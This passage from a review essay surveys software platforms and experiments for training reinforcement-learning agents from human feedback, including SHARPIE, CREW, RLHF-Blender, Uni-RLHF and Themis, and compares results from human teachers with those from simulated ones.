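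SHARPIE's documentation divides the software into a participant interface, a web server and a runner. The interface is a web page that shows the task and collects key presses, text or ratings. The web server synchronises the participants and agents in a session. The runner contains the task and the learning algorithms, and can run on a different machine from the web server. A key press travels from the interface through the web server to the runner, which combines it with the other inputs, advances the task by one step and returns a new picture by the same route. The agents run in the same process as the task, so their actions don't cross the network. A laboratory can start several runners to hold sessions in parallel.

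A database connects all of this. It has an entry for each experiment, with the number of episodes, the target frame rate and a setting for whether the task waits for a participant's input. Each experiment contains sessions, which contain episodes, and each episode has one record per time step, with the state, action, reward and time. The database also stores when each participant gave consent or withdrew. Because it links participants to sessions as well as to their feedback, it would show that a person took part even if they gave no feedback.

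The revised 2026 manuscript, also titled *SHARPIE*, distinguishes four ways for people to take part in the interaction between agent and task. They can send messages, choose or override the agent's actions, act in the same environment as the agent, or supply rewards. An experiment can combine these. To test whether the software covers all four, the developers connected an existing method or game for each.

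| Way in | Method or game | What the person does | Lines of code | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | SayCan | types an instruction, which the agent turns into skills it can carry out | 17 | 5 |
| Actions | DAgger | shows the right move in states that the agent has reached | 65 | 5 |
| Shared environment | Overcooked | cooks alongside the agent in a cooperative game | 29 | 6 |
| Rewards | TAMER | marks the agent's moves as good or bad | 31 | 5 |

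These numbers are low partly because the developers counted only the code that sends inputs, actions and pictures to the right place. They left out the code that trains the agent, the code that simulates the task, comments and blank lines. Much of the DAgger code updates an old version of Super Mario Bros and translates button presses. The manuscript gives the DAgger code's length as 43 lines in one place and 65 in another. The counts do support the narrower claim that SHARPIE spares researchers from writing most of the networking code. With TAMER, for example, feedback arrives at unpredictable moments while the training program runs in a fixed cycle, and a researcher who starts from scratch has to write the networking code that brings the two together.

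The manuscript calls these four cases replications, but connecting a method to a platform does not repeat its human study. Repeating the Overcooked study, for instance, would require the original agents, which depend on outdated code, and a new group of participants. The manuscript reports no results from human participants in any of the four cases, and its speed tests used simulated participants. Some of the public demonstrations on SHARPIE's website, including a game of tag for two people, involve no learning, but the agent in the TAMER demonstration learns from the visitor's feedback.

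The developers submitted the manuscript to the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, but the list of the conference's papers in the Reinforcement Learning Journal, RLJ (2026), does not include it. The published account of the platform is a three-page paper, *Towards an Experimentation Platform for Hybrid Human-AI Sequential Decision-Making* (2025). SHARPIE is therefore a promising design, but its use with human participants has not yet been shown.

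### Fifty teachers and three games

The platform in *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) is the best evidence that live experiments can go beyond a handful of participants. It is built on Unity, a program for making video games. A powerful computer runs the game and trains the agent, and participants connect to it from ordinary machines. A person can join as a player, who controls a character, or as a viewer, who gives feedback to an agent. CREW can also record eye movements, brain activity and heartbeats, and synchronise these recordings with events in the game. Zhang and colleagues also include simulated teachers, but tell researchers to use them only to find bugs.

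Fifty people each took part in the CREW study for about 40 minutes. They spent ten minutes on six tests of abilities such as reaction speed and mental rotation (imagining how an object would look from another angle). Each person then taught an agent to play three games: five minutes of bowling, ten minutes of finding treasure in a maze, and ten minutes of hide-and-seek against a programmed opponent. The experimenters finished within a week by running sessions in parallel.

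The agents learned with c-Deep TAMER, a modern version of TAMER. It trains one neural network to predict the teacher's feedback and another to choose the actions with the highest predicted feedback. Ordinary RL algorithms trained for the same amount of time but learned only from the game's own rewards. Agents taught by the 15 participants with the best test scores beat ordinary RL by about ten points in bowling, learned faster in the treasure game, and did about as well in hide-and-seek. Results across all 50 participants were similar, though their agents were weaker in the treasure game.

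The original study of Deep TAMER had nine participants and one game, bowling. A researcher could have concluded from it that the method works well in general, but the larger study suggests that the method has trouble with harder games.

Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, GUIDE, with 50 adults on the same platform and in the same three games. The participants had no training in the games or the algorithms and received $20 per session. They rated the agent continuously by moving the mouse over a window next to the game. The software adds the rating at each step to the game's reward. In the treasure game, the agent loses one point at every step and gains ten for finding the treasure, so until it finds the treasure, good and bad steps earn the same reward. If a participant rates one step 0.5 and the next 0, the agent receives −0.5 and −1, and can start learning at once.

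During the ten minutes of human feedback, another neural network learns to imitate the participant's ratings. It then replaces the participant for ten more minutes of training.

In bowling, all the methods scored about the same. In the two maze games, agents trained with GUIDE had a success rate up to 30% higher than ordinary RL, and reached the same level as ordinary RL in half the time. Averaged over all 50 participants, GUIDE was ahead of c-Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also found that in the treasure game, after two minutes of feedback, the agents of the 15 participants with the highest test scores explored the maze faster than ordinary RL agents. This may explain part of the advantage.

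This is good evidence that ten minutes with an untrained person can help an agent in a task with rare rewards. It's weaker evidence that continuous ratings are better than clicks on "good" and "bad". GUIDE learns from both the person and the game's rewards, while c-Deep TAMER learns only from the person, so the game's rewards may account for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how they assigned people to methods or the order in which people used them. If participants used GUIDE second, they had already practiced with the other method.

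The experimenters also compared the participants with a programmed teacher, which rewarded the agent for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer to it. They treated its results as an upper limit because its feedback had no errors or delay. Agents trained by the best human teachers came closer to this limit than the average participant's agent did. An experiment with only the programmed teacher would have overstated how well the method works with people.

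GUIDE also replaces each participant with a simulated teacher for the second half of training. This teacher is a network trained to imitate the participant's ratings from the first ten minutes. It can't adopt a new standard as the agent improves, though Zhang and colleagues expect people to do so. They checked the network by inspecting its ratings of attempts it hadn't seen. A stricter test would let some participants continue for the full 20 minutes and compare their agents with those the network taught in the second half.

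Neither study shows whether the agent has to learn during the session. To find out, researchers would need to have one group of participants teach a live agent and another rate recordings of agents at similar stages of training. If agents trained on each set of ratings performed equally well, the live agent would be unnecessary, at least for that task. The most direct evidence so far is the pilot by Knierim and colleagues in which the agent followed a fixed path, but it concerned only the teachers' tone of voice.

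### The price of a live agent

A live experiment has to keep the person, the agent and the task synchronized. In a shared game such as Overcooked, the software must send a picture, collect the participant's key press, get the agent's action and combine the two before calculating the next picture, many times a second. With more participants, it either waits for the slowest connection or goes on without that person's input. *SHARPIE* reports that the platform runs at full speed on a local network but slows considerably when participants are on another continent. The software also has to work out which of the agent's moves a late click refers to. TAMER does this by spreading each click over the moves of the last few seconds.

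In a live experiment with continuous ratings, the agent can't learn faster than a person can watch. An attempt in the treasure game lasts up to 15 seconds, so a participant may see only 40 attempts in ten minutes. The experimenters used 100 attempts just to test each saved version of the agent. By contrast, in the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent also practises between answers. Researchers who run live experiments are therefore limited to tasks that an agent can learn in minutes and algorithms that can update without making the participant wait. Each session also needs its own computing power. In both studies, the experimenters used desktop computers with a fast graphics card.

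These demands keep samples small. According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier studies of real-time teaching had fewer than ten participants, who often included the system's designers. A sample of 50 is a clear improvement, but each participant trained only one agent per game with a given method. Some agents learn faster than others by luck, so a weak agent may have had a poor teacher or an unlucky start. *B-Pref* uses ten agents for each condition. A participant who trained that many in the treasure game would need 100 minutes for a single method, and the teaching would change over that time as the participant grew tired and probably more skilled.

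The same uncertainty affects the findings on ability. In the CREW study, higher scores on three of the tests, including mental rotation, correlated with training better agents in the treasure game. Five usable tests and three games give 15 possible correlations, and chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. Three in the same game are probably more than luck, and spatial ability plausibly helps people judge an agent in a maze. Still, Zhang and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion from these results.

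Live feedback is also hard to reuse. Participants may praise a move in the sixth minute because their agent played badly in the fifth. A new algorithm would have produced a different agent by then, and the same people might have judged the same move differently.

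## The view that feedback should be collected in a standard form and reused

Feedback from a live session is hard to reuse, so Metz and colleagues prefer to have people judge recordings and to save the answers in a standard format. Reuse matters partly because people's time is expensive. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, add that results with human answers vary a lot with the set-up and the number of people answering. If two groups train their algorithms on the same answers, a difference in scores can't come from the answers, as it may when each group collects its own.

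There is good evidence that the set-up affects the feedback people give. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes three studies in which experimenters rephrased the question, trained participants in a model of preference, or showed them numbers derived from that model. Each of these changed the preferences people expressed. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that an interface for exploring and comparing groups of clips produced more useful feedback than one that shows pairs. These effects also make reuse harder, because shared answers still depend on the wording and screen used to collect them. A dataset should therefore include the instructions participants read.

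### A record that any laboratory can read

In RLHF-Blender, Metz and colleagues classify feedback along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Granularity | a single state, a segment or a whole episode |
| Origin of the behaviour | the person watched it, or the person produced it |
| Relation | about one piece of behaviour, or about several relative to each other |
| Content level | particular states and actions (instances), or general features |
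| Intent | to evaluate, to instruct, to describe, or none |
| Expression | explicit, such as a click, or implicit, such as a glance |

The software then stores each piece of feedback in four fields: the target, the content level, the information and the metadata. Suppose participant 14 in a Frozen Lake experiment prefers crossing 212 to crossing 87. The participant then goes back to the second move of crossing 87, where the agent pressed "down" beside a hole, and replaces it with "left". In simplified form, the two records are:

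- ⟨ {episode 212, episode 87}; instance; evaluate: ranks 1 and 2; participant 14, 10:32:07 ⟩
- ⟨ state at move 2 of episode 87; instance; instruct: action "left"; participant 14, 10:33:40 ⟩

A demonstration fits the same four fields because the software saves the person's own crossing as a new episode and uses that episode as the target. If feedback isn't about a particular crossing, the target can be "all".

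Storing feedback in a common format still leaves open how a learner should use it. The comparison can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula. The correction contains only one action, so the software has to continue playing from the corrected move before it can compare two paths. Because the ice is slippery, the corrected crossing may still end in a hole. Metz and colleagues leave such choices to the researcher, who can train one reward model per feedback type and average their predictions, or train a single model on all the feedback.

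Metadata such as response times may prove as useful as the answers. People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this to learn how much better one option is, not just which is better. Some people are generally slower than others, so the method compares response times only within similar groups, such as the answers of one participant. If a participant took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, training favours a larger gap in predicted reward for the first pair. In tests on artificial data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match a standard Bradley-Terry model. The response times in those tests were simulated, so the saving with people could be smaller. To try the method, a laboratory would need to log when each question appeared and when the answer arrived.

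### Finding out why feedback is bad

Metz and colleagues list six factors that can affect the quality of feedback. They think an experiment can separate the effects of three: the feedback type, the task, and the agent's progress when the person judges it. An experimenter can assign all three at random. One participant might compare clips of a beginner agent in Frozen Lake while another rates clips of an expert agent.

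The other three are the participant's personality, their knowledge, and the mental effort the feedback takes. Experimenters can measure these only partly, because they are mixed up with each other and with other factors. An experimenter can't make a participant patient, and a patient participant may also know more about the game. Effort depends on the task, the feedback type, and how much the participant already knows.

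Metz and colleagues suggest using such experiments to estimate the rationality parameter β, for which researchers who simulate teachers usually just assume a value. As a simplification, Metz and colleagues treat β as a weighted sum with one term per factor:

β = α_type·β_type + α_task·β_task + α_progress·β_progress + …

In the simplest version, all the weights are equal. If an experiment gave values of 5 for comparisons, 1 for the task and 3 for the stage of training, β would be their average, 3. A person with this β would choose a segment with a reward of 10 over one with a reward of 9 about 95% of the time.

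A sum cannot represent interactions between factors. Comparisons might be easier than ratings in a walking task but harder in a maze, where two paths can fail for different reasons. The rewards in different tasks would also have to be on the same scale, because otherwise the meaning of β would vary between tasks. Measuring every combination directly would capture the interactions, but five feedback types, ten tasks and three stages of training already make 150 combinations. Metz and colleagues accept that a full analysis is generally infeasible, and give this as a reason for a flexible platform on which many studies can each cover a part.

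Estimating β also requires some clips whose true reward is known. An experimenter can show these at the start of a session, or mix them in throughout to find out whether the participant's judgment changes. The experimenter can also ask the same question twice and see whether the answer is the same.

### Why the recordings come first

RLHF-Blender can also train an agent while the participant gives feedback. Metz and colleagues advise against this because a live set-up may need careful synchronization and tuning.

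Recordings also give the experimenter more control. If a collection includes episodes from agents at several levels of skill, the software can show the clumsy agents first and the skilled ones later, so that every participant sees the same improvement at the same point in the session. The experimenter can then fairly compare whether, and how much, participants' standards rise, which is hard when each participant has trained a different agent.

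But this imitation of progress continues whatever feedback the participant gives. A person who rewards every fall will still see the robot learn to walk, and may notice that their feedback has no effect. People who only click on clips might also make less effort when nothing depends on their answers, as the teachers did in the pilots by Knierim and colleagues. Metz and colleagues propose a display that estimates how well the participant's feedback is working, which would help with motivation, but the clips would still not respond to that feedback.

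### What the platform's developers did next

As of 2023, Metz and colleagues had not yet tried RLHF-Blender in a large user study, and they warned that such a study might lead to substantial changes in the design. Their next publication on the subject, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), was conceptual and extended the classification of feedback.

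In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, they then tested six types of feedback together, but used a program to generate the feedback. The ten tasks included robot walking and motorway driving. For each type, they trained reward models on 10,000 pieces of feedback, and then trained new agents on the predicted rewards. Comparisons, the usual choice, had no clear advantage. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally produced the best agents, while demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. Descriptions also held up better than ratings or comparisons when errors were added to the feedback.

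A program produced the descriptions, so the result for them is little evidence about feedback from people. The program sorted all the recorded situations into 10,000 clusters and attached the average true reward to each. To do the same, a person would have to put a number on 10,000 typical positions of a robot's joints. The experimenters recognise that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

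They also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. The combination did as well as the best single feedback type on a running robot, but no better than the average type on a two-legged walker. The value of collecting several types of feedback at once, which was a main argument for RLHF-Blender, therefore remains uncertain even with simulated teachers.

The project page for *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes human feedback as a next step. dblp's January 2026 bibliography, *Yannick Metz*, lists later work by the lead developer of RLHF-Blender, and none of the titles mentions a study of people using the platform. RLHF-Blender is better established as a way to organise feedback than as a tool for experiments.

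### A hundred workers and thirty tasks

Yuan and colleagues built a similar platform, Uni-RLHF, and did use it with people on a large scale. A query sampler picks the segments to show, either at random or by a criterion such as how much the predictions of several reward models differ for them. The interface plays the segments in a browser. A translator turns each response into numbers and stores them in a shared database, so that many people can give feedback at once. For a comparison, (1, 0) means that the first segment is better, (0, 1) that the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) that they are equally good.

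The platform accepts comparisons and four other feedback types:

- Attribute feedback is a separate comparison for each of several qualities, such as speed and length of stride.
- A rating labels one segment as good, average or bad.
- For visual feedback, the software outlines every object in a picture and the person removes the irrelevant ones.
- For keypoint feedback, the person marks the decisive moments in a clip, such as picking up a key.

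Only Uni-RLHF's ratings and comparisons clearly match feedback types on RLHF-Blender's list. Uni-RLHF has no demonstrations or corrections, and its outlined objects only loosely resemble RLHF-Blender's descriptions. Because the two platforms have different standard formats, a laboratory that wanted to combine their data would have to write a converter.

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 workers aged 18 to 45, none of whom had done research in RL or robotics. The workers read a description of the task and the rules for judging it, then studied five examples that the researchers had answered and explained. They also had to play for at least ten minutes before judging Atari games. To filter the data, the researchers mixed in questions that experts had already answered and discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy on those questions. They also checked answers during the work and rewrote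 the task description when they saw a common misunderstanding.

To test these steps, the researchers had experts label 300 segments from a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Five workers then labelled segments under each of three conditions. Accuracy was lowest with the task description alone, higher with the examples, and highest with both examples and filtering, where 98% of the labels matched the experts'.

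This agreement is impressive, but the instructions left little room for opinion. In the turning task, a car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, a car that stays on the road beats one that crashes, and otherwise the faster car wins. In several of the Atari games, the better clip is the one with the higher score. Because the workers mostly applied the researchers' criteria, the labels are consistent and easy to reuse. A researcher studying what people themselves consider good driving would need new labels.

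Yuan and colleagues report that the collection contains more than 15 million steps over 30 tasks, counting every step of every clip. Workers answered 2,000 queries for each of 29 tasks and 4,000 for the remaining one, or 62,000 in total. Most clips last 200 steps, so a single answer comparing two clips often covers 400 steps. The number of queries is therefore a better measure of how much the workers contributed.

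The experimenters then used *offline RL*, which trains an agent entirely from recorded behaviour. They trained a reward model on the workers' comparisons, used it to assign a reward to every step in an existing set of recordings, and ran three offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) on the labelled recordings. They tried two kinds of reward model, a simple network that scores each step by itself and a transformer that takes earlier steps into account. The table shows average scores for three simulated robots that walk, hop or run, where 0 matches random movement and 100 matches an expert agent.

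| Algorithm | Hand-written reward | Human comparisons, simple network | Human comparisons, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

The strongest argument for sharing answers is that one set can be used to compare many algorithms. With the hand-written reward, the three algorithms are about five points apart. With human answers and the simple network, they are 23 points apart, so an algorithm's success with a good reward function is a poor guide to how it will do with human feedback. IQL leads with the simple network, but TD3BC is slightly ahead with the transformer. Each score comes from only three runs, so the small differences may be luck. A live experiment would have needed new sessions for all six combinations of algorithm and network, and the participants would have taught six different sets of agents.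 Here the same answers were used for all six, and anyone can add a seventh method without recruiting participants.

The large-scale experiments used only comparisons. Yuan and colleagues tested attribute feedback on one walking robot and keypoints in two mazes, which is too little to establish how the other types of feedback perform across tasks. The attribute test suggests a way to make answers more reusable. An ordinary comparison fixes the mix of qualities being rewarded when the worker answers, but in this test workers judged speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and resemblance to a human separately. The researchers could therefore choose a new mix after collecting the judgments, and a single trained agent could speed up, slow down or change its height on request.

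### Demonstrations, explanations and a thousand bots

Gerstgrasser, Trivedi and Parkes introduced CrowdPlay in 2022 to collect demonstrations, which Uni-RLHF doesn't do. The platform, now retired, let crowd workers play standard RL tasks in a web browser, alone, with another person or with an AI agent, and recorded their play. The developers published a large dataset of people playing Atari 2600 games and studied how incentives, including on-screen feedback during play, affected data quality.

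Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026) think people might give better feedback if they could see why an agent acted as it did, so their more recent platform, *Themis*, adds explanations. Under each of the two clips, the software can show a second copy with a heat map over the parts of the picture that most influenced the agent. If a robot walks past a door, the map might show whether the door affected its behavior. Themis works with more than 200 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds, and researchers can add their own methods of explanation.

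It is unknown whether the explanations help people, because the published training experiments used a simulated teacher. Chouliaras and colleagues report that the explanations made no difference to the results and only made the experiments longer. This is unsurprising, since a simulated teacher does not use the heat map.

The test with one thousand users also ran without human participants, using bots that followed a script to log in, watch videos and submit answers. Half the bots connected from Virginia and half from Oregon to a server in the developers' laboratory. At full load the median response time stayed under 0.1 seconds, although responses were slower in the first minute, when the bots were logging in. Renting a suitable server would cost less than 20 cents an hour. This is good evidence that an ordinary computer can handle the traffic, but the test didn't measure how many of a thousand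 real participants would understand the question or stay until the end.

Themis is also less suited to reuse than the other platforms. Its crowdsourcing database deletes the answers after passing them to the training system, which stores the two segments and the preference. A researcher who wanted to share response times or compare participants would have to save that information first.

### Situations that nobody judged

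The main weakness of recorded feedback is that it covers only what past agents did. Suppose none of the recorded crossings of Frozen Lake enters the top right corner, a dead end above a hole. Nobody has judged that square, so the reward model estimates its value from what it learned about other squares. If the estimate is too high, a new agent will head for the corner. Training therefore tends to lead agents to places whose value the reward model overestimates. If people were still giving feedback during training, someone would soon see clips of the agent in the corner and rate them poorly, but a fixed dataset can't correct the mistake.

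In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested agents that received all their feedback at the start of training, from a program that answered the queries. In the video game Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over, because the reward model had captured only part of the game. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

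A reward model can also be accurate on recorded behaviour and still train new agents poorly. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, the learned rewards for a four-legged robot called Ant closely followed the true reward on recordings that the models had not trained on, but new agents trained on those learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true one. For a humanoid robot, the match was poorer, yet the new agents came close to expert level. Metz and colleagues recommend using recordings from a mix of skill levels. These recordings had such a mix, because they came from 20 stages in the training of four expert agents, but that was not enough to prevent the failure in Ant.

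The experiment doesn't show why Ant failed. The new agents may have reached positions that the recordings didn't cover, or the reward models may have been wrong about a few positions that mattered a lot. Because the true reward is known in this task, the experimenters could easily check by comparing the reward models' errors on the new agents' behaviour with their errors on the recordings. If the errors were much larger for the new agents, missing coverage would be the likely cause.

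Fixed answers can still be enough. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, new agents that trained on people's ratings of recorded clips did only slightly worse than agents that trained on simulated ratings. The tasks were fairly simple, though. In one, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and in the other, a one-legged robot hops. Offline RL, which Yuan and colleagues used in their experiments, also reduces the danger, because these algorithms discourage actions that are rare in the recordings. But this keeps the agent close to what earlier agents did, so an agent trained on recordings of ordinary walking is unlikely to learn a somersault.

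To teach a simulated walker somersaults, Yuan and colleagues went back to collecting answers during training, with people judging the agent's recent attempts through the web page. After every 50 new answers, the software retrained the reward model and recalculated the rewards for all the stored experience. The walker learned to do consecutive front flips from 200 answers.

In tests of Themis, performance in the game Ms. Pac-Man sometimes dropped sharply just after the software retrained the reward model, perhaps because the agent had to adjust to the new rewards. A laboratory can still add people's answers from such a run to a shared dataset for others to use, because a comparison of two clips, unlike much of the praise given during a live session, doesn't depend on how well the agent usually plays. Teaching an agent a new skill may require more feedback from people, but only on behaviour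 that nobody has judged yet.

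## Do results with simulated teachers hold for people?

Results with simulated teachers can hold for people in three senses that are easy to confuse: the program and the person give the same answer to the same query, agents trained on their answers perform equally well, or competing algorithms rank in the same order. A researcher who only wants to choose between two algorithms needs the ranking to hold, and it would hold even if every algorithm scored ten points lower with human answers.

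A simulated teacher can rank systems much as people do even if it often disagrees with them on individual judgments. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models to judge pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 65% of pairs. To imitate people's inconsistency, Dubois and colleagues combined 13 variants of models and prompts and reversed a quarter of the judgments at random. Reversals at that rate would lower GPT-4's agreement with people to about 58%. They then ranked eleven chatbots, once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. Among only the chatbots they had trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94.

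The 65% is also less of a failure than it seems, because the human annotators agreed with one another on only 66% of pairs.

In studies of robots and games, researchers usually score every agent by the task's hand-written reward, which the simulated teacher also uses to give feedback. People may want something slightly different, and an agent that learns to do what they want will lose points, so the scores favour agents trained by the simulated teacher. Dubois and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge the chatbots that had learned from human feedback.

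### Do people and programs give the same answers?

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared human answers about three-second clips with those of a program like the Oracle in *B-Pref*, and describes the disagreement as "quite high" in all its tasks. In one pair of clips from a maze, the program preferred the clip in which a four-legged robot was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the person preferred the other.

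The human teachers in this study were the researchers, who had written instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen, even if it was closer to the goal. Part of the disagreement between the human and simulated teachers therefore comes from their different rules, and a programmer could remove that part by adding a penalty for falling to the simulated teacher's rules.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, collected many more answers, from 2,033 crowd workers. The tasks were to make a simulated two-legged robot stand, walk or run. The first round used the same 200 pairs of clips for all three tasks, and 50 workers judged each pair. The majority answer matched the simulated teacher's in 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

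Many of the mismatches were mild. The program never declared a tie in this round, but the crowd did fairly often, and each tie counted as a mismatch. A tie pushes the predicted rewards of two clips together, which usually does less damage than a wrong choice.

The workers also disagreed among themselves, so no program could match all of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was about 0.1 in the first round, when the robot was moving more or less at random, and 0.45 in the last. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives about 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement among human labellers.

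### Do the agents turn out equally good?

Christiano and colleagues made the oldest comparison of human and simulated teachers in deep RL. In their eight simulated robot tasks, a person's answer was between half as useful as a program's and equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, which learned better from people. The people had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this hint turned out to be useful.

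In seven Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human answers. The agents mostly did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents with the same number of simulated answers, and often about as well as agents with 40% fewer. Two games stood out:

- In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the program has little to reward. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one that learned from the game's own score with a comparable algorithm.
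- In Qbert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. With simulated answers, the agent eventually came close to ordinary RL.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) calls the Enduro result superhuman and adds that the method failed in Breakout as well as Qbert.

Each human result is a single run, while the simulated ones are averages of three or five, so small differences mean little. Christiano and colleagues suspect that part of the shortfall came from contractors answering at an uneven rate, which concentrated the feedback on a few stages of training, rather than from their judgment. A better schedule could fix this without any change in the answers.

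Metcalf and colleagues ran each condition ten times. In their results, a score of 1 means an agent did as well as one trained for the same time on the true reward.

| Task | Same answer in round 1 | Score after round 1, people | Score after round 1, program | Score after last round, people | Score after last round, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
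| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

After the first round, in which people and the simulated teacher judged the same clips, their answers agreed least on the running task, yet the agents they trained differed least on that task. How often the teachers agreed therefore didn't reliably show how much their agents would differ.

Agents taught by the crowd did better at first than those taught by the program. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd's ability to call a tie, whereas the program always picked a winner, even between clips of aimless flailing whose differences hardly mattered. The two groups of agents performed similarly over nine further rounds, and those taught by the program moved ahead only after the last one. By then the clips showed nearly correct behaviour, and the program could still measure small differences that people probably couldn't see. One agent that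 the crowd had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground.

After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained on only the 100 pairs on which the crowd agreed most. This gave lower scores than training on randomly chosen pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and made little difference for running.

Yuan and colleagues often found the opposite pattern in their offline RL experiments, with crowd answers producing better agents than simulated ones. The two kinds of answers gave very similar results in Boxing, Enduro, Pong and a driving task in which another car cuts in. These are some of the tasks where they diverged:

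| Task | Simulated answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout (game score) | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Qbert (game score) | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Driving, left turn (success rate) | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Driving, cruising (success rate) | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Large maze, CQL with simple network | 1.7 | 44.5 |
| Small maze, CQL with simple network | 93.7 | 64.0 |
| Walking robot, TD3BC with simple network | 86.0 | 26.3 |

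A simulated teacher can be weaker than human ones, as in the left-turn task. The task's reward function balances eight factors, and an agent trained directly on it succeeded only 53% of the time. The simulated teacher could hardly do better, because it took its answers from the same function. The crowd followed simpler rules, and their agent succeeded 70% of the time. In Breakout, many short clips earn no points, so the simulated teacher has to rate them as equal. A person can see which player is about to miss the ball, which may explain the gap between human and simulated teachers in that game.

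Feedback from human teachers worked badly on Qbert in 2017 but well in the study by Yuan and colleagues. They used recordings that already contained reasonable play, and they also trained and checked their workers. The set-up of the experiment seems to matter more than the game.

The results in the last three rows of the table depend heavily on the reward model. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the simple network with the transformer, scores with simulated and crowd answers were within four points of each other in all three tasks. A researcher who had tried only the simple network would probably have blamed or praised the crowd for the gaps seen with that network.

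### Do competing methods keep their order?

Most of these comparisons used one method at a time. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated teachers are good enough for developing and refining methods, but they trained all their agents with the same learning method, so they did not test whether two methods would rank in the same order with people as with simulated teachers.

Kim and colleagues tested whether results with simulated teachers hold for people, using three reward models. One scores each step by itself, another has a memory of earlier steps, and the third, their own transformer, also learns which moments matter most. The table shows average scores over eight runs.

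| Tasks | Teacher | Single steps | Memory | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Mazes | people | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Robot arm | program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | people | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Walking and hopping | program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | people | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |

In the mazes and with the robot arm, the models rank in the same order whether a program or people give the feedback, even though the program and the people often disagreed about individual clips. In walking and hopping, the memory model does best with the program and the transformer does best with people. This reversal comes from one of the group's four datasets, for a hopping robot whose scores varied by about 30 points from run to run. Without that dataset, the transformer does best with both teachers.

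Kim and colleagues warn that simulated teachers can mislead. The size of the differences between methods supports this warning better than the order of the methods does. In walking and hopping tasks, the transformer beats the single-step model by half a point when the simulated teacher gives feedback and by 21 points when people do. Testing only with the simulated teacher would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

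*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also reports mixed results. Its new method had the best average with both human and simulated teachers, but one of the methods it was compared with did much worse with simulated answers than with human ones.

The clearest failure is in Yuan and colleagues' tests of six combinations of algorithm and reward network on robots that walk, hop or run. TD3BC with the simple network ranked first with simulated answers, scoring 74.8, but fifth with crowd answers, scoring 51.9. It did worse with the crowd in all nine tasks, so a single task can't explain the drop. A researcher who relied on the simulation would have chosen it over IQL with the simple network, which scored 73.3 with the crowd. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.37, compared with the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues found for chatbots, though it is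 based on only six combinations.

The order of the methods can change because some tolerate errors better than others, and tests with a teacher that is always right don't reveal this difference. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* tested error tolerance by adding errors to the answers. Its method stayed stable up to an error rate of 20%, while the scores of some competing methods fell by as much as 73% on particular datasets.

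### Two methods tested on both kinds of teacher

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to reduce the number of questions a teacher must answer. Before the first question, their method labels every step in recordings of a randomly moving agent with the lowest possible reward. The reward model gives aimless movement a low score from the start, so the teacher can spend more time on better behaviour.

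Muslimani and Taylor added this step to four existing algorithms and tested them with simulated teachers on nine tasks. The step helped significantly in 23 of the 36 combinations and never did significant harm. They then recruited 16 people. Seven taught an agent to swing up a pendulum, with 40 comparisons, and 12 taught one to swing up a pole on a cart, with 48. In each task, which took 1 to 1.5 hours, a participant taught one agent with the new step and one with the standard algorithm PEBBLE.

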